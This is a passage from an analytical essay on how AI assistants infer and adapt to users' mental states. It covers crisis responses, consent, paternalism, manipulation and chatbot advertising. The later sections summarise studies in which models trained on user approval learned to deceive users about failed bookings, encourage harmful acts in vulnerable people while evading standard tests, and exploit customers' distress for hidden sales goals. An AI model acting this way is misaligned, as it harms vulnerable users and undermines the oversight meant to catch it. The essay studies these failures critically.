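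These scores also depend on what the company counts as appropriate, and even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. People probably disagree less about how to answer a request for instructions than about how often to mention a helpline in a long conversation, so the multi-turn scores are harder to interpret.

Progress in 2026 was uneven. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, but that fix applies only in its own apps. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5's replies meant to reduce harm were sometimes too long and detailed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerged from context, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Both results matter because a model can easily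 improve on one at the expense of the other.

### What each response takes from the user

Suppose a user named Theo asks for help with a cover letter and adds that some nights he hopes he won't wake up. A banner with crisis resources takes a moment of his attention, but he still gets his letter and no one else learns what he wrote. He can dismiss the banner if he was only being dramatic about his job search, but its weakness is that he can also dismiss it if he meant what he wrote.

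Changing the reply imposes slightly more on the user. The assistant could ask Theo whether he is having thoughts of suicide, and then help with the letter. He might find the question awkward, but it responds to something he chose to say. It is also closer to what Whiteside would have done for Rottenberg, and harder to overlook than a phone number. The imposition is greater if the assistant keeps returning to the subject after he has answered or, because it thinks he is fragile, gives him a worse letter without telling him.

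How much Theo loses from a refusal depends on what he asks for. Refusing to help with the letter would deny him something useful without making him safer. Refusing to give him information he could use to hurt himself is justified, even if most people who ask for it are in no danger. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest, so the user loses little.

Raine's parents want more than this. Their lawsuit proposes that ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when the user discusses methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025). This would stop a user from getting past a refusal by asking again in the same conversation. But it would also cut people off while they are confiding, and they might turn next to a less careful source. They would lose less if ChatGPT kept refusing requests about methods but continued the conversation.

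Contacting another person risks the most harm, because Theo's sister can't forget a message sent by mistake. It is also the only one of these responses that can bring someone to his door without any effort from him. Trusted Contact reduces the risk by letting him choose the person and having people check the software's assessment. But it would probably not have reached Rottenberg, who wanted her conversations kept private. She might have told ChatGPT much less if she had expected it to report her.

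Reiley has asked whether the law should require chatbots to report such conversations (Axios, *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide*, 2025). In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report imminent threats against others to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Reporting every case would also be a huge undertaking, since NPR calculates from OpenAI's figures that more than 1.35 million people a week, or about 8,000 an hour, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT. Most of them will not die by suicide, and no known method can identify those who will.

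Wilcox suggests having a trained person join the conversation and ask what is going on. If the assistant offered this and Theo could say no, he would give up much less than if his sister or the police got a message. He would also get more help than from a phone number he has to call himself.

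## Consent, and asking instead of inferring

Premise 5 is that users agree to adaptation, or would agree if the assistant asked, but they could be agreeing to several different things. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her write an email requesting sick leave. From that request, a model could plausibly infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health.

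Alice could let the assistant store what she wrote. She could also let it draw conclusions, such as that she is burned out, and even let it treat her differently because of them. Suppose that a month later she asks for comments on her application for a promotion, and the assistant softens its criticism of a weak second page because it has inferred that she is burned out. She might not mind the storage or the inference, but still be furious that the assistant softened its criticism.

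### What accepting the terms covers

When Alice opened her account, she accepted the terms of service. These can cover data storage fairly well, because a company knows in advance what it keeps and for how long, but they cover inferences drawn from that data less well. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to anticipate what a model can infer from their text, so Alice can't have had much idea which inferences she was allowing.

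The terms don't settle how the assistant may treat her. Alice wouldn't learn from a line about personalizing her experience that an assistant may hold back criticism when it thinks she is tired. She can't easily object afterwards either, because she never sees the frank comments it withheld. She also accepted the terms once, perhaps years ago, but the assistant treats her according to how she seems today. Privacy law may require more than this for health data, but a company can comply with it without Alice knowing why her feedback was gentle.

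Other people might learn what the assistant has concluded about the user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that when an assistant deals with other people on a user's behalf, its choices can reveal information about the user that those people can't see directly.

Whether an assistant needs Alice's permission to adapt to her should depend on how much the change could harm her and whether she would notice it. It can say it hopes she feels better without asking, but it should get her permission before withholding criticism she asked for. People constantly adapt to each other without permission, and a colleague who knew Alice had been ill might reasonably soften some comments without asking first. But Alice knows what she told her colleague, can see the colleague hesitate, and can say, "Be honest, it's bad, isn't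 it?" She has much less chance to do this when software acts on a conclusion she has never seen.

### Eighteen people judge 215 inferences

Monteiro and colleagues tested how people react to conclusions about themselves. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that extracted facts from their messages and then inferred things they hadn't said. Each inference linked back to the messages behind it. Participants each rated eleven or twelve inferences. They chose half of these, and the tool added the ones it ranked most sensitive among the rest.

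On five-point scales, participants averaged 4.0 for comfort with the inferences, 4.3 for feeling interested and 1.7 for feeling upset. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The inferences that made participants most uncomfortable were both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort score of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. One participant said, "Oh, my God, it knows," after reading that she might be socially isolated.

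Participants also disliked being misrepresented. They rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. In one case, the tool had recorded a single request as a lasting habit. A system that infers stages could easily make the same kind of mistake, such as recording that a woman is in recovery because she asked how her mother should come off sleeping pills.

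Comfort varied most with who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.8 if ChatGPT used it to improve future conversations, 2.6 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.3 if outside apps used it to act on the person's behalf. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns averaged 3.6 for ChatGPT's own use.

This seems to support premise 5, but the question was about improving conversations, which sounds like a benefit. The study also didn't give anyone a gentler or blunter answer based on an inference. One participant thought relevant ads were less intrusive than an assistant that changes how it talks to you, saying of the latter, "I think that's when it gets creepy." Another felt they had already "consented and signed away that violation" in exchange for help with emails. The two would probably disagree about Alice's second page.

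A sample of 18 is large enough to reveal several kinds of objection and the reasons behind them. It can also show a big difference in how the same people feel about two uses, such as ChatGPT's and an advertiser's. But it can't show how common a reaction is. Even if the 18 users had been chosen at random, finding 14 who disliked at least one inference would be consistent with a true share from about 52% to 94%.

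The participants weren't randomly chosen, either. All lived in the United States, and most used AI every day. Someone who dreads this kind of analysis is also unlikely to upload their chats to a tool that performs it. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT might draw different ones.

### Showing users the model's picture of them

Alice could correct a wrong conclusion about her if she could see it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users what a model infers about them as they chat. It covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not moods or psychological stages.

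The researchers used an open version of Meta's Llama 2, so they could examine the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To find out which gender the model had inferred for a user, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and trained a simple classifier on the resulting numbers. To change the inference, they added a fixed pattern of numbers that pushed it toward "male" or "female", and had the model answer again. Users could make this change by clicking an arrow.

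Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the model's inferences about their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time. Across all turns, its inferences were correct 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

Some of the effects on the answers would have been hard to guess. When one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the model shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. In a separate test, after the researchers made the model treat the user as poor, it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed there weren't any. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Someone could agree to let an assistant guess their income without agreeing to be given false information about flights.

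Participants strongly wanted to see the model's profile of them (6.1 out of 7) and to control it (6.0). Five were uncomfortable with what the model had inferred, but one participant said that if the profile was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it." Another said a poor person might find it unpleasant to have to mark their own status as low.

A dashboard showing users their inferred psychological stage could be unpleasant to use. A widow might open it and see herself labeled "in denial", and a man who drinks too much might have to move a slider toward "relapse" to get useful advice. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that young people wanted to inspect how mental health chatbots make decisions. But it warns that a discouraging prediction, even an accurate one, could put them off the chatbot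 and mental health services in general.

Newer research has come closer to psychological states. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), researchers identified internal signs of a model's assumptions about users, such as whether they wanted emotional support. Adjusting these signs made the model less sycophantic, though the researchers caution that they may have changed something correlated with the assumptions rather than the assumptions themselves.

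Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a way to read and rewrite what a model believes about its user:

1. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user.
2. A small add-on compresses the model's internal numbers for that conversation into just 128 numbers.
3. A second copy of the model, which hasn't seen the conversation, receives only those 128 numbers and the questions.
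4. Training adjusts the add-on until the second copy gives nearly the same answers as the first.

The 128 numbers then contain most of the model's inferences about the user. In a small Llama model, editing the numbers to change a chosen inference changed the model's answer about it 78% of the time. But answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time, so a user who corrected one mistake could unknowingly introduce another.

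Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's belief about a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a harmful request. A user who could edit every belief could therefore remove the model's reasons for caution, which limits how much control a company can safely offer. Letting users see and dispute a belief about danger would be safer than letting them delete it.

Holmov and colleagues did not test their method with users, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) only proposes a tool, Latent Mirror, that would let people inspect and change what a model infers about their goals and emotional cues. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes an interface that shows users the model's own state instead of its inferences about them. So the evidence that people like this kind of control comes mainly from TalkTuner,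 which did not show users an assessment of their mental health.

### The case for asking

Asking the user is often simpler than inferring a stage and then explaining the inference. When Omar mentions his two weeks of medication, the assistant can ask whether he is still smoking. The answer would separate the man who has already quit from the two who haven't, and asking about his plans would separate those two. PUMA had to infer the stage and was often wrong.

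Asking Omar what he wants might be even better: "Would a plan for quitting be useful, or are you still deciding whether to?" This doesn't depend on any theory of stages. It also deals with most of the consent problem, because Omar knows what he has told the assistant and chooses how it will treat him. If he says he just wants to know whether the pills cause nausea, the assistant can answer that without discussing his smoking.

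Smokers seem willing to answer such questions. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a University of Toronto chatbot on 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, with instructions for motivational interviewing that the team had refined with experienced counselors. Participants rated how important quitting was to them, how confident they were of succeeding and how ready they were to quit, each from 0 to 10, before the conversation, right after it and a week later.

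| Rating | Before | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The gains in confidence and importance after a week were statistically significant, but the gain in readiness was not. Confidence rose for about 60% of participants, stayed the same for 28% and fell for the rest.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of this the chatbot caused. Ali and colleagues also selected participants largely for their low confidence. Some had probably rated themselves unusually low that day and would have scored higher a week later anyway. The participants were paid, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Higher confidence doesn't mean that participants quit, and their readiness hardly changed. The team plans a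 randomized trial comparing the chatbot with a simpler digital program.

These smokers' answers to three quick questions before the conversation are useful even without a control group. On average, they thought quitting was moderately important and felt moderately ready, but had very little confidence that they would succeed. An assistant that relied on a label such as "contemplation" would have missed this, and might have explained the dangers of smoking to people who mainly doubted that they could stop.

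Asking doesn't remove all inference. The Toronto team told its chatbot to hold off on planning until the smoker was giving fewer reasons to keep smoking, so it still had to infer readiness from what people wrote. But a counselor who misjudges that moment can ask whether the smoker is ready, and the smoker can say it's too soon.

### When people can't or won't answer

Asking works poorly when the condition itself affects the answer. A man who drinks a bottle of whiskey a day may sincerely say he doesn't have a problem. A woman in a manic episode may say, perhaps truthfully, that she has never felt better. Someone who is suicidal may say he is fine because he wants the helpline messages to stop or fears that the assistant will tell somebody.

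Questions about facts can help with the first two. "How much have you slept since Sunday?" is easier to answer honestly than "Are you manic?" But people can lie about facts too, and someone in danger may be unable to answer a series of questions. So an assistant should not treat "I'm fine" as overriding everything else the user has written.

Users' answers are also unreliable when the right answer gets them something. If an assistant asks why someone wants dangerous information and provides it when the reason is good enough, people will quickly learn what to say. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, forbids asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The rule is sensible, but it shouldn't discourage an assistant from asking a user like Theo about suicidal thoughts, since the purpose there is to help him.

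Questions can also be a burden. Many people who want to lose weight would resent being asked about eating disorders before getting any advice. An assistant could make an offer instead: "If you've ever had trouble with restricting food, tell me and I'll leave out the numbers." Ruth could accept this without explaining herself, and everyone else could ignore it. The offer would have to come before the calorie target, though, and Ruth might ignore it because she wants the numbers. If she has already mentioned barely eating in college, the assistant should act on that without waiting for her to accept.

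*Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure* (2025) proposes that when a sensitive subject comes up in conversation, mental health chatbots explain how they use people's data. This is more useful than terms that users accepted before they had anything to keep private. The proposal includes only a plan for a study, so its effect is unknown. An explanation of data storage could easily seem cold to someone who has just described a miscarriage.

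### Soft and hard paternalism

When a person's answer may be unreliable, the assistant has to decide whether to act against it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed this kind of problem in *Harm to Self* (1986), a book about when the criminal law may protect people from their own choices.

Soft paternalism allows others to interfere with a dangerous choice only if it isn't really voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed, drugged or acting under a compulsion. The one exception is that they may interfere briefly to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows them to overrule a competent adult who understands the danger and has freely chosen it. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

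A standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passerby may pull him back, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows the bridge is unsafe, a soft paternalist would let him cross.

Suppose a user named Leon writes after a bad weekend, "Don't help me find a drink." A month later, on a Friday evening, he asks which bars near the station are open late.

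A hard paternalist could refuse on the grounds that drinking is bad for Leon, whatever he now wants. A soft paternalist would first want to know more. Leon may have a craving he will regret giving in to. He may be meeting his sister and planning to drink cola. Or he may have decided, after thinking it over for a month, that he no longer needs the rule.

The assistant could reply, "Last month you asked me not to help you find a drink. Do you still want me to stick to that?" This repeats what Leon said without accusing him of relapsing. If he says he is meeting his sister, the assistant should give him the list. If he says he has thought about it and changed his mind, a soft paternalist would also give him the list, perhaps with some reluctance.

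If a user writes that his hands are shaking and he needs a drink now, the assistant has good reason to doubt that he is choosing freely. But a refusal alone would be a poor response, because shaking can be a symptom of alcohol withdrawal, which can kill. The assistant should tell him to get medical help right away.

### Instructions for a future crisis

Leon's message from last month might also count as an instruction for exactly this evening. People sometimes call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. Psychiatric advance directives let patients say, while they are well, how they want to be treated if they become too ill to decide. Gamblers can ask casinos to turn them away for a fixed period, and many of these schemes don't let them cancel early.

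This offers a way to respect Leon's autonomy while refusing what he asks for, because he chose the refusal himself. It could also justify refusing him when he seems calm, which soft paternalism alone would not. But "Don't help me find a drink" is a poor contract because it has no end date and doesn't say what the assistant should do if he asks anyway, which is presumably the situation it was meant for. Leon may have wanted a firm refusal, or he may only have been asking the assistant not to suggest wine with dinner.

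The assistant could have cleared this up at the time by asking Leon what it should do if he changed his mind, and how long that instruction should last. He might have said, "Until New Year, make me wait an hour and tell me to call my brother." He would then have agreed to specific treatment while he was thinking clearly. He could cancel the rule later, and the change would take effect the next day.

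With a fixed delay, the assistant also doesn't have to judge whether Leon is able to make decisions. Psychiatric directives normally take effect when a clinician finds that the patient can't, but an assistant has no clinician to ask and is a poor judge of this itself. If Leon was only meeting his sister, an hour's wait inconveniences him little. He can also find a bar on his phone's map in ten seconds, so the arrangement will help only if he still partly wants it to.

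The assistant also has to remember the instruction. Claude's memory leaves out health topics unless the user turns on a setting to include them, so Leon's request might not carry over to the next chat. He would have to agree to have health information stored to be treated the way he asked.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI wants its models to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe. Under the October 2025 version of its rules, an instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person if the two conflict. If that applied across chats, Leon's request for a bar would cancel his message from last month. But under the same rules, the assistant should also push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, then respect the user's decision. So ChatGPT could remind Leon of what he said, and should give him the list if he still wants it.

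Users can override the default guidance on supportive conversations about mental health, but not the ban on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The recommended reply leaves out the flights and suggests rest and talking to someone. This fits soft paternalism well, since lack of sleep is a reason to doubt the decision and the user can still take the trip later.

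In another example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday item that could be used for self-harm. The recommended reply expresses concern and mentions a crisis line but doesn't answer the question. The caution is reasonable, but someone who can't pay the rent may also be packing to move out. Asking directly about suicide would at least show that person why the assistant was worried.

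OpenAI also tells its models not to follow higher-level instructions silently if these change a reply in ways that would mislead the user. If such an instruction had caused the assistant to go easy on Alice's application, this rule would be a reason to tell her. But the rule has an exception for instructions marked as confidential, and users can't tell when it applies. The rule also fits badly with the unannounced model switching that ChatGPT users discovered in September 2025, although a separate system made those switches.

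These arguments about autonomy are weaker for children. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, leaves more to Claude's judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to consider their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favor the user's autonomy. Claude would therefore usually do what OpenAI's rules require, which is to give Leon a reminder and then the list.

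But Anthropic also tells Claude to be warier of requests to loosen its behavior than of requests to be more careful, which gives Leon's earlier message more weight. Under the constitution, users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection, and the same test could support holding Leon to his rule. Claude could, however, wrongly assume that Leon would agree with it on reflection. If Leon had set the hour's delay and the end date himself, Claude wouldn't need to guess what he would endorse.

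## When adaptation becomes manipulation

Premise 6 is that the system acts for the user's ends, although a system like PUMA could serve a company's ends just as well.

Suppose a user named Nora, whose husband died in March, talks to an assistant most evenings. He left a tax bill that she has two months to pay. On Monday she is distraught, so the assistant waits until Thursday, when she is calmer, to bring up the bill. A different assistant waits for a night when she writes that the house is unbearably quiet, and then offers her a plan with longer conversations for $20 a month.

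Both assistants infer how Nora feels and time what they say accordingly. Most people would call only the second one manipulative, and a good account of manipulation should explain why.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys many attempts, including the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers things like subliminal advertising as people imagine it. Neither assistant bypasses Nora's reason in that way, because she reads the offer, thinks about it and can say no.

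The philosopher Jason Hanna has a weaker version, in which manipulation uses nonrational means that make a person's deliberation worse. This version separates the two cases because the first assistant waits until Nora can think clearly about the bill, while the second waits until she is worse at judging whether she wants the plan.

Feeling low can be a good reason to want something, so the company could fairly reply that Nora most needs companionship on a lonely night, and that nobody objects when a shop puts out umbrellas because it's raining. But loneliness, unlike rain, can make people worse at judging what they are being sold. The plan also renews every month, while Nora's loneliness may pass by morning. An assistant designed only to help her could keep her company that night and mention the plan the next day.

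The philosopher Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The second assistant fits this definition because it uses Nora's loneliness to make the sale. The first also responds to a weakness, since she can't face paperwork on Monday, but it works around the weakness instead of exploiting it.

Rudinow's account depends on what counts as a weakness. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs work through fear, but according to the encyclopedia they aren't obviously manipulative. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, whereas loneliness has little to do with whether a subscription is worth $20.

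Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends openly tempt him with martinis, he knows what they are doing and can resist or give in. Other friends, who know he worries about his weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He decides not to drink and agrees that this is the better choice, but Susser and colleagues say these friends have manipulated him.

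By this standard the second assistant is manipulative, because Nora sees the offer but not the reason it came that night. The first assistant may be too, since it never told her that it was holding the bill back. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same authors, describes online manipulation as covert influence that also exploits a vulnerability. Under that description, the first assistant is probably not manipulative. The objection is still serious, because Nora might have wanted to know about the bill on Monday, and the assistant's good intentions don't entitle it to decide that for her.

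The hidden-influence account has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which most people consider manipulative even though they are obvious to their target. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who notices a guilt trip still makes her own decision, even if for a bad reason. Many people will find this reply too lenient.

### Would it survive disclosure?

These accounts suggest a practical test of asking whether the influence would still work if the assistant explained it. The first assistant could say, "Monday was a terrible day for you, so I waited to bring up the tax bill." Nora might thank it or tell it never to do that again, but she would still deal with the bill. The second would have to say, "You sounded lonely, so I thought you'd be more likely to buy this," which would probably end the sale.

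The explanation has to be specific and come at the time, so a line in the terms of service wouldn't count.

Failing the test is a strong warning, but it doesn't prove that the influence is harmful. A surprise party fails because telling the guest would ruin it, and it is usually harmless. Passing the test doesn't prove that the influence is fair either, since someone desperate enough may be told exactly what the assistant is doing and still buy the plan.

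### A model that learned whom to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user approval alone could teach a model to exploit people, even if no one designed it to.

They started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. Other language models played its users and gave conversations a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the replies that users liked more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeated. The researchers tried four kinds of conversation:

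- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
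- **Politics:** the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

These results follow partly from the setup, which rewarded bad behavior. In the more important experiment, most users gave sensible feedback. Williams and colleagues gave a minority of users in the therapy conversations backgrounds implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and had them approve of harmful encouragement. The rest seemed independent and approved of good advice. Even when the vulnerable group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility.

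Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language missed this. Scores often barely moved even when the model was trained only on vulnerable users, and when those users made up 2% of the training data, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Such tests use general questions, which lack the personal details that trigger the harmful replies. Averages also hide the problem. If 2% of users were vulnerable and a model gave terrible advice to all of them and to nobody else, a random sample of its conversations would show a failure rate of only 2%.

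The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but borderline conversations got through the filter, and training still rewarded the harmful behavior in them. In therapy and politics, the model could learn harmful behavior from those conversations alone. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to catch.

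The model's written reasoning is also relevant to premise 6. When the researchers gave the model private space to think before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. This reasoning may not show how the model chose its words, but it is a good reason not to accept a system's expressions of concern as evidence that the system serves the user.

The experiment is now two years old and involved no real users. The researchers saw similar harm emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models, but those are also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. The researchers argue that the result matters as long as a few real people reward replies that are bad for them, which is easy to believe.

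A milder version soon happened in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT overly flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had probably contributed, and that its usual tests had looked fine. This supports the theory's claim about approval, but there was no sign that the update singled out vulnerable people.

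### Assistants with something to sell

A company can also tell an assistant which option to promote. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who says money is extremely tight and can choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, it wrote that it would "strongly suggest" the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now."

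This case is useful for the disclosure test because the customer can see the appeal to their poverty but not the airline's instruction. If the assistant added that the airline had told it to promote vouchers, few customers would follow the advice.

The researchers tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. For each decision, they identified which of two options a model preferred, then instructed it to promote the other. Each customer message came in two versions, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." The researchers measured exploitation as the share of replies that used the customer's situation as a sales argument. The targeting effect was how much more the sales goal raised that share for the first customer than for the second. With invented numbers, if the share rose from 2% to 20% for the poor customer and from 1% to 9% for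 the comfortable one, the targeting effect would be 18 minus 8, or 10 percentage points.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open models, the targeting effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. These effects rose to 11.6 and 15.8 points when the instructions offered the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer wanted and feared. Models usually responded to distress by promising relief. When customers said they had nobody to talk to, models most often offered to be the one they could rely on, but these customers were not more likely to be exploited overall.

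Targeting isn't inevitable, though. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4 mini often pushed it, but used statements of money trouble less than statements of the opposite, and in one case advised a customer who was short of money against the purchase it was supposed to promote. The newest Gemini model tested did target users, with effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money trouble.

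Outsiders can detect some of this. A detector trained to distinguish exploitative sales talk from other sales talk was right 79% of the time when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models used as judges averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the assistant was instructed to hide its goal, the detectors could barely identify whether it was promoting something on a company's behalf.

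Jiang and colleagues used invented customers who each sent one message, so they measured what assistants say, not whether anyone gives in. They cite another experiment in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful, so customer satisfaction is poor evidence for premise 6.

### Facebook and insecure teenagers

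Companies were interested in users' emotional states long before chatbots. In May 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. The newspaper said that Facebook could infer from posts, pictures and other activity when people as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless", and that advertisers could use its platform to reach them at those moments.

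Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target ads. Susser and colleagues note that the company didn't deny that it could use such insights to influence vulnerable teenagers. The episode is evidence that a company could infer these states and discussed them with marketers in mind, but not that anyone sold a product this way. The outrage after the news report also suggests that such targeting would do poorly on the disclosure test.

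### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

The evidence is better for companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners and mostly earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps.

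PolyBuzz answered goodbyes with an emotional appeal to stay 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for those five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and is run by a public benefit corporation, never made such an appeal. One app is a small sample, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

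The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Another 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The wording of the neutral goodbye differed slightly between the two experiments.

| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit the app |
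|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

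Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. The reported increase of up to 14-fold sounds large because hardly anyone sent another message after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. Among a sample of those who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening.

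These appeals count against the view that manipulation must be hidden, because "I exist solely for you" is overt and still worked. The results also suggest that users' annoyance won't protect them from the more effective tactics. Clingy and threatening replies made people want to quit the app, but "one more thing" kept them longest and caused no measurable backlash.

The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies wrote or intended the appeals. The models may have learned them from romantic fiction or from training that rewarded long chats. The apps also didn't need to infer the user's mood, because he had just said he was leaving.

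### Advertising in AI chats

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In January 2026, the company announced it would test ads in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and $8-a-month plans.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see users' chats. Keeping the first promise would rule out anything like the airline voucher. The company's help page says that ads won't appear near discussion of personal health, mental health or politics, and that accounts identified as belonging to minors won't get them. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, include a category of "sensitive user contexts" and take into account the context of a conversation as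 well as its content.

Southern reported in August that OpenAI's rules for ads in ChatGPT had changed four times since March (*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). Some health and finance companies can now advertise, though still not beside conversations about a user's own health.

The data ChatGPT uses to choose an ad depends on the user's settings and location. In the American test, it drew on chat history unless the user turned personalization off, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) explains that personalized ads in the European Union use earlier chats and require consent. Generic ads use the current chat, the user's location, device type and the time of day. Advertisers can also upload email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular ChatGPT users. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) reports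 this from tests by the news site 404 Media. OpenAI told 404 Media that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can use it to select who sees an ad, and that advertisers can't see who matched.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize ads and other content on its platforms, with no way to opt out of that use specifically. It said it would not show ads based on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

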